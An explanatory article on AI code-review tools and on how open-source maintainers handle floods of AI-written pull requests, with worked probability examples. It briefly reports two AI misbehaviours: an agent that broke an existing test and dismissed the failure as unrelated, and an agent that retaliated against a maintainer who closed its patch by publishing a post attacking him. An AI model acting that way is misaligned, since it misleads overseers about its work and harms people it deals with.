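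Anthropic's review product, announced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), divides the work similarly but has less authority. Several agents look for different kinds of fault, then another step checks their findings against how the code behaves and ranks them by severity. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product doesn't approve or block changes, but customers can write their own rule to block merges based on its findings. An average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, while at Cloudflare the median review takes under four minutes and the average cost is $1.19.

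### How many faults it finds

The strongest results so far come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran the reviews in GitHub's Copilot. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of these bugs in review and the other half only after the merge. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then had agents review those pull requests without telling the agents that there was a bug.

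Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped human review. But agents' detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on two of the company's own codebases, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Ruth's clear description of her fix could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

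*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for older and smaller models. The best found about a third of 174 known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, even though the AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team could therefore be pleased with an AI reviewer's comments even if the reviewer misses most of the bugs.

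A clean report should reassure Tom more when the AI reviewer has a higher detection rate. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and the reviewer never flags a sound one. If it catches 72% of faults, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.90), or 3.0%. With a detection rate of 33%, the chance is 6.9%. With a rate of 8.1%, it is 9.3%, so Tom learns almost nothing from the report. Even 3.0% is slightly above the 2.8% at which he should read payment code closely.

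### What false alarms cost

Anthropic, the vendor, says its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but this doesn't show how many wrong comments people ignored. Cloudflare gives no false-alarm rate. It reports that engineers used the "break glass" override on 0.6% of merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), but they needed it only when the system blocked them.

Independent tests have found weaker results. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested AI reviewers on 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 that didn't. With the best combination of tool and model, only about 17% of comments matched a change that people had made. The test was strict, because it counted valid points that the human reviewers had missed as false alarms. The models are also now old. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code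 more.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 made about six comments per review. If each takes Tom two minutes to read, he spends 12 minutes on a review. Changes by unknown authors have a 10% fault rate, so if a missed fault leads to five hours of extra work, reviewing one of these changes saves 0.10 × 0.72 × 300, or about 22 minutes. Reviewing one of Ruth's changes saves only about 7 minutes, less than the 12 Tom spends reading the comments.

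Ranking the findings helps, because the first comment alone identified the bug in about 42% of cases. If Tom read only that comment on Ruth's changes, he would spend two minutes and save about four.

An AI reviewer's comments can also draw attention to less important issues. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-generated reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save them time.

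### A second review may find different faults, or miss the same ones

An AI reviewer can produce different reviews of the same work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. When the same model reviewed the work twice, only about half of the errors found by either review were found by both (52.2% overlap). In *VeeReview* (2026), an AI judge scored 19 pull requests three times each under identical conditions and gave only five of them the same overall score every time.

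This makes it risky to rerun a review until it comes back clean. If a reviewer has a 72% chance of flagging a particular fault, there is a 63% chance that at least one of three independent reviews will miss it. Submitting only the cleanest review therefore makes a fairly good check a poor one. Combining the findings from all three would be better.

How much combining reviews helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. If each of two reviews misses a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

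*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent, 19.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1. The same calculation applies if one of the two reviews is the writer's own check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and reviewer from the same model family are likely to share blind spots, and that without a separate specification the reviewer can only check the code against itself. If the agent read "valid until 30 June" as the start of that day, a reviewer built on the same model may read it that way too. If Ruth specified that codes work until midnight at the end of the day, the reviewer would have something to check against.

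Using a different model for the second review may help, but the evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material to be reviewed. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The study is also small and has a single author.

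Yang and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models. On average, the first five comments of a single GPT-5.6 Sol review caught 57.3% of the bugs. Combining three of its own reviews raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Both combinations cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list worked better, at 62.7%, and cost slightly less than the original review.

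A review can also look clean because it never finished. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a system in which one company's agent reviews the work of another company's agent. They found that the system could report success after the reviewer had received only part of the input. In Anthropic's product, a failed review doesn't block the merge, so Tom should check that the review ran before he relies on it.

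### When a review changes the code

A mistaken review comment wastes time, but it can do more damage if another agent acts on it. The AI company Imbue tested this in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). One agent fixed issues from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a second reviewed the result, and a third changed the code in response. The mean score did not change significantly, and more than 70% of trials had the same score before and after the changes. Some of the edits still improved the code in ways that the tests didn't measure.

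In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated and finished.

Imbue then had the reviewer check 15 solutions that already passed every test. It raised issues with eight, mostly missing tests, and the edits that followed broke one solution. Sonnet was more likely to overreach when the reviewer explained its findings at length. It changed an average of 46 lines after a full explanation and 19 after a summary, compared with 11 and 9 for Opus. The worst failures disappeared when Sonnet was allowed to skip fixes it wasn't confident about.

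Another experiment shows that the choice of reviewer matters too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 contest-style problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Repaired | Broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
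| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang concludes that the more capable model should do the reviewing. The counts partly support him, but Codex also had much less to repair. Codex repaired three of the 10 faulty programs Claude had left, as many as Claude did when it reviewed its own work. The two reviewers differed more in how often they broke correct programs. Codex broke 12% of Claude's, while Claude broke only 3%.

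The better the original code, the more this damage matters. If a reviewer repairs a share *r* of faulty changes and breaks a share *b* of sound ones, its edits help only when

*pr* > (1 − *p*)*b*

where *p* is the fault rate before the review. When Claude reviewed Codex's work, it repaired 79% of the faulty programs and broke 6% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would repair 2.6 of every 100 changes by Ruth and break 5.8. The most successful pairing in the experiment would make her code worse.

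Those rates probably overstate the danger in the shop. The reviewers couldn't run the code and had to submit a complete program even if they had nothing to correct. The experiment also tested only one pair of models, both since replaced. Still, the results suggest that an AI reviewer should comment on Ruth's code without rewriting it, and that CI should run again after any edit.

### What an AI reviewer can take over

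An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, so it can read the fortieth change of the day as thoroughly as the first. Anthropic's system assigns more agents to larger changes and finds issues in 84% of those with more than 1,000 changed lines. But Yang and colleagues found that agents became worse at detecting issues as diffs grew or mixed several kinds of change.

An AI reviewer can also catch routine faults before Tom looks. At Cloudflare's median speed, Ruth would have its comments in under four minutes and could correct a mishandled boundary before Tom opened the pull request. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked harmless enough to get a quick approval but would have broken a service's login. Its AI reviewer flagged the change as critical, and the engineer later admitted they wouldn't have caught it.

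In Yang and colleagues' comparison, AI agents did better on severe bugs and reliability bugs, while human reviewers did better on problems that make code hard to maintain. This supports using an AI reviewer for the first search for faults on nearly every change, as long as it comments only on the important ones. Yang and colleagues would let agents handle the whole review only for narrow changes that could do little harm, and want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything more consequential.

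Some judgements depend on information that isn't in the code. Cloudflare's AI reviewers often lack information about why engineers designed a system in a certain way or whether a change takes it in the right direction. They can flag a change that alters how other services use a program, but can't verify that all those services have adapted. In the shop, Tom might know that the warehouse team plans to replace the voucher system next month, so even a correct improvement to it would be wasted effort.

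A person also has to decide whether the shop wants the change. An AI reviewer can check that discount codes expire at midnight British time, but the owners have to decide whether customers abroad should be able to use them until midnight in their own time zone. If that means adding a rule for every country, Tom has to ask who will maintain those rules after Ruth moves to another team.

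## How do open-source projects handle AI-written changes from strangers?

Suppose Tom also maintains a small open-source library that the shop and many other businesses use to calculate expiry times. A pull request arrives from an account he has never seen. It changes how the library handles the end of summer time and includes tests and a long description. Tom has no record of the author's work. He can't tell whether an agent wrote the code or whether anybody read it before submitting it, and if he asks, an agent may write the reply.

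Maintainers have always judged strangers on thin evidence, such as a profile and a few earlier contributions. Julien Danjou argues in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that a pull request used to show that someone cared enough to spend hours on a project. He admits that plenty of people sent poor changes and vanished at the first comment, but even a poor change took enough work to keep the number of pull requests manageable.

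Suppose a typical change to Tom's library takes four hours to write by hand and half an hour to review. If he has ten hours a week for reviewing, he can review 20 changes, which took 80 hours to write. If an agent needs only five minutes of its operator's time for each change, one stranger can fill Tom's ten hours with 100 minutes of work.

According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, most contributors act in good faith, but even well-meant submissions can overwhelm maintainers when they arrive faster than anyone can review them.

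### Apache DataFusion's growing queue

In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026) describes how he and his fellow maintainers responded to a growing number of pull requests to Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine (the part of a database system that works out how to answer a query). The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Based on the pace and the replies, Lamb believes most of the new pull requests came from short prompts with little or no human review.

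Lamb (2026) writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he used to put newcomers first, because the project needed people to write code and he felt that anyone who had learned the project, its programming language and its procedures had earned a review. By October he had reversed that order, because his comments often drew what looked like unedited agent output within minutes, while long-standing contributors waited weeks for him. He now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that another contributor has approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere.

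The project also changed its rules:

- Contributors without write access, the permission to change the project directly, can have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers close pull requests from prolific authors much sooner if nobody answers review comments or an agent evidently wrote the answers.
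- CI runs in each contributor's own copy of the project and uses that person's GitHub capacity.

Moving the tests had the clearest result. On some autumn days, CI jobs had waited more than seven hours to start, and after the move they started within minutes. But the number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb reported on 1 December. It might have grown faster without the limit, but a limit per person can't hold down the queue when more and more people join it. For example, 170 people with three pull requests each are enough to keep 500 open.

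Lamb has also become stricter about the changes themselves. He checks approved pull requests before they are merged, because some maintainers seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved. He repeatedly asked one author to read the generated comments and explain them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 and became much easier to check.

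Some of the damage was visible only across several pull requests. Different authors had each added a special case to how DataFusion plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch introduced new bugs that produced wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and started on a general design. A stranger who asks an agent to fix one failing query has little reason to notice the other patches.

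### What maintainers report elsewhere

In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors never disclosed their use of AI. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI-generated work, often called "AI slop", according to the foundation's own report, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026). The estimate was 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In these larger projects, burnout had replaced code quality as maintainers' main worry, and 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

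In the same survey, 61% of contributors said they read AI-assisted code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and only 5% admitted to little or no checking. Some may overstate how careful they are, but both sides could be nearly right. If 5 contributors in 100 send unchecked work, and each of them opens six pull requests while the others open one each, 30 of the 125 pull requests (24%) will be unchecked.

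The estimates are impressions from only 234 respondents, who chose to take part in the survey. The Linux Foundation offered them a discount on its training courses. The figures for large projects come from an even smaller group.

In the survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier to start contributing, but only 12% thought it had improved trust in their communities, and 53% disagreed. 46% expected newcomers to need more mentoring, which would fall to the people who already have too much to review. Fewer expected newcomers to need less mentoring. Carter puts that figure at 22%, while ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」* ("25% of pull requests are junk code, but generative AI lowered the barrier to open source") gives 32%.

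### When reviewers are willing to spend the effort

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked what an AI-written pull request needs before reviewers will spend time on it. The respondents appear to be the same 239 practitioners as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry conditions regardless of who or what wrote the code. For AI-written changes, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description of the purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Vague, generic descriptions were the most common reason to put off a review (64.9%), followed by missing tests and very large changes that hadn't been split up (51.0% each).

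Passing tests were necessary for many respondents but rarely sufficient. If a refactoring passed CI, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 19.7% if AI did. Tests that cover only part of a program's behaviour can't confirm that a refactoring left all of it unchanged. As in the questions on trust, the survey asked about the human-written version first, and this order may exaggerate the gap.

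Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but lacks a rationale, validation or an owner. The stranger's change to Tom's library would lack all three. If the description leaves out which time zone went wrong, Tom has to find the problem himself. If the tests don't reproduce it, he has to write one that does. If the author disappears, he will have to repair the code when it fails next October. Someone who had met the bug could have explained it in five minutes, but working it out might take Tom an hour. He might spend that hour even if the code is right, because the debt has little to do with correctness.

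Most respondents still wanted to give newcomers a chance. When they suspected that someone had submitted AI-written code and did not plan to stay, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood the code before reviewing it, and only 12.6% would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. They cared much more about how newcomers behaved during the review than about their past. A professional response to the first feedback was highly or extremely influential for 82.4%, and proper evidence of testing for 81.2%, but an active GitHub profile for only 23.4%.

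These preferences seem to contradict Lamb's list, which favours prior contributors and established accounts. They differ partly because some signals are available earlier than others. Tom can't see how a stranger responds to feedback until he has read the change and given feedback, which is the effort he is trying to ration. He can see past contributions, account age and evidence of testing beforehand, so evidence of testing is unusually useful for strangers.

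### Do the filters judge the sender or the change?

Many projects have no written rules. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey reported more rules, with 35% of projects formally allowing AI assistance and 10% banning it. But people who answer a survey about AI are probably more likely to belong to a project that has discussed it.

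The main filters differ in what they judge and in whom they stop.

| Filter | What it judges | What gets past it | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | How the author says they made the change | AI-written work from anyone who says nothing | Possible suspicion |
| Limit on open pull requests | How much one person submits | One poor change each from many people | Almost none for a first change |
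| Known contributors only | The sender | Poor work from people already inside | The chance to take part |
| Ban on AI-written code | How the maintainer thinks the author made the change | AI-written code that doesn't look it | Loss of a useful tool, or a false accusation |
| Evidence of testing | The change | Working code that nobody needs | Extra work before submitting |

#### Disclosure

Maintainers like rules that require contributors to disclose AI assistance. In a survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other infrastructure software, over half of respondents wanted contributors always to disclose it, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases. But these rules rely on contributors' honesty, so they work worst on the contributors who worry maintainers most.

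Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, nearly all from autumn 2025 onwards. Contributors disclosed AI use in the descriptions of only 13.9% of these pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Some of the rest may have involved no AI, since the labels reflect maintainers' opinions. A disclosure rule, like the kernel's "Assisted-by" line, exposes only the contributors who are honest to extra scrutiny, and it won't shorten maintainers' review queues much.

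#### Limits on open pull requests

In June 2026, GitHub introduced a built-in limit on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open. Contributors who reach the limit can't open another until one of theirs is closed or merged, but maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set limits for all their projects at once (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

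The developer Vincent Schmalbach defends pull request limits because they don't require anyone to guess whether AI wrote the code, they make prolific contributors choose which changes matter most to them, and they don't affect a newcomer with one pull request. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project says his team wants to review pull requests again. The post quotes people from three satisfied projects but gives no before-and-after figures. GitHub also concedes that a limit within one project doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of others.

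The data from Raskin and colleagues suggest another weakness of limits. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had only one. Even a limit of one per person would have let in at least 60% of them. In Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, 256 people sent 291 flagged pull requests, so limits would have stopped very few. The study didn't count pull requests that maintainers left unflagged, so some of these people may have had many more open. Still, a limit is more useful to a project like DataFusion, where one account can open 12 pull requests in an evening, than to one where hundreds of people each send a single poor change.

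#### Known contributors only

In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators. Danjou compares this to bolting the front door for lack of a better lock. The tldraw project, which makes a drawing tool, had already closed all outside pull requests. Its creator, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want someone else to write the code if that was the easy part.

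His question is a fair one. If an agent can turn a good bug report into a patch in minutes, Tom may prefer the report, because he can then direct the agent himself. Lamb makes the same point about contributors who only pass messages between him and their agent. But a contributor who has used Tom's library with foreign time zones for years knows things about it that neither Tom nor his agent does, and refusing all outside contributions excludes that person too. It also leaves the project without new maintainers to take over when Tom gives up.

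Milder versions also depend on who sent the change. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article marked as AI-generated, reports that GitHub added exemptions from its limit in October for older accounts and for people with enough merged pull requests in the project. The article argues that open-source projects have settled on judging changes by who sent them instead of what they contain.

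Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers cited problems with the change itself, such as a wrong fix, a duplicate or a failed build, more often than they cited the author's profile or said only that the code looked AI-generated. The study's categories for problems with the change add up to 669, though one pull request can count under several. Maintainers cited the author's profile for 82 pull requests, and for 117 they said only that the code looked AI-generated.

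#### Bans

Projects can enforce a ban on AI-written code only when somebody recognises the code as AI-written. Sometimes the accusation rests on little evidence. Maintainers suspected 117 pull requests merely because they looked AI-generated, and bots flagged another 54 in the same way. A newcomer who writes stiff English or very tidy code by hand can't easily disprove such an accusation. Alex Gaynor, who maintains cryptography libraries for Python, says he doesn't care whether somebody used a language model, only whether the result is poor.

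The terminal program Ghostty permanently bans anyone who submits bad AI-generated code, according to Danjou, and puts their name on a public list that other projects can use. This may deter people who value their reputation, but it is a heavy penalty for a beginner's first mistake. It is also less effective against an agent acting alone. Danjou describes an agent that submitted a patch to Matplotlib. A maintainer closed the patch because the project reserves some tasks for people, and the agent then looked up the maintainer's history and published a blog post calling him insecure.

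#### Evidence of testing

Maintainers can judge a change by the evidence submitted with it, which a newcomer can provide on the first day. Rahman and colleagues' respondents suggested matching the evidence to the risk, such as a plan for undoing a change to a database's structure or a screenshot of a change to a page. Tom could ask for a test of what happens when the clocks go back, which should fail on the old version of his library and pass on the new one. Schmalbach reports that Kubernetes goes further, requiring contributors to understand and explain AI-assisted changes and answer review comments themselves.

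Meeting the requirement takes honest newcomers some time, but they learn about the project as they do it. An agent can also produce much of the evidence, so somebody still has to read the tests' expected results.

Testing also can't show that anybody needs the change. Raskin and colleagues found 92 flagged pull requests that maintainers considered pointless. Requiring a link to a reported problem wouldn't have helped much, because 66.6% of the flagged pull requests already had one. Agents can pick a problem from a project's public list as easily as people can, and in 15 cases maintainers objected that the author had taken over a problem assigned to somebody else. Requiring a maintainer's agreement before anyone writes the code would be more useful. Tom can read a two-sentence proposal in a minute and turn it down before there is a diff to review.

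For a library like Tom's, a low limit combined with requirements for a failing test and an agreed proposal would probably work better than any rule about AI. All three apply equally to people who write code by hand.

### What honest newcomers lose

Projects are merging newcomers' changes less often. Rahman and colleagues summarise an analysis of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If projects would otherwise have merged half of these contributors' pull requests, they now merge about 41%.

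The estimate doesn't show that other people's slop has hurt honest newcomers. Suppose a project used to receive 100 pull requests from one-time contributors and merged 50. If 22 worthless ones now arrive as well and the maintainers reject them all, the merge rate falls from 50% to 41%, although every honest newcomer fares exactly as before. To measure any harm, researchers would have to compare how changes of similar quality fared before and after.

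Filters can even help newcomers as a group. Suppose Tom receives 100 pull requests from strangers in a busy month, 25 of them slop, and has time to read 50. If he picks 50 at random, about 37 or 38 of them will be good. A filter that stops 80% of the slop and, by mistake, 20% of the good requests would turn away 20 slop requests and 15 good ones, leaving 60 good requests and 5 slop. If he then picks 50 of those at random, about 46 will be good.

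The filter is still unfair to some contributors, because 15 of the 35 changes it rejected were good. If it filters by account age, it rejects the same people every time, however good their work is. When Tom picks at random, someone with a month-old account who misses out once may still be picked another time. A filter that rejects changes without tests also makes mistakes, but contributors can add the missing test and resubmit.

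How much this matters depends on how common slop is. Danjou quotes a developer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If that were true of Tom's whole queue, the same filter would turn away 72 worthless changes and only two good ones.

Rahman and colleagues think maintainers can treat contributors differently and still be fair, as long as rejected contributors can try again. Tom may therefore close a stranger's pull request quickly if he says what is missing and how to reopen it. Maintainers often skip this step. Of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, 97.9% closed without merging, half of those within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of them, and 339 of those came from two projects. Raskin and colleagues think fatigue is the most likely explanation, though some maintainers may have a policy of not answering. Even a tired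 maintainer could send a standard reply that names the missing test, since it would take one click. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, which suggests that most flags were fair or that most contributors didn't care, but discouraged beginners might also leave without protesting.

Lamb admits that his new order creates a chicken-and-egg problem for people with no track record, but he is confident that motivated newcomers will find a way. They may do so by using the software, reporting problems carefully and joining discussions before they write code. But that takes longer than sending a patch, and it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

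### Better reports at curl

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, shows that the quality of what strangers send can also improve. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the project in 2025 as overwhelmed by AI slop in its security reports. Seven reports once arrived within sixteen hours, and Danjou records that fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be real. Stenberg ended the programme that paid people for finding vulnerabilities, which had run for seven years.

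By April 2026 he said the slop had stopped. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that he was receiving more and more "really good security reports, almost all done with the help of AI". Ending the payments probably drove away people who had been submitting reports on the chance of a reward, and better models may have made the remaining reports more accurate. The two changes came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

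Tom would find security reports easier to judge than pull requests. A report claims that there is a specific fault, and if it includes working steps to trigger the fault, he can check it without knowing the sender or accepting any new code. Even so, curl's experience is a reason to review strict rules from time to time. Stenberg removed the reward for sending rubbish but kept accepting reports from strangers, so he still received the good ones.
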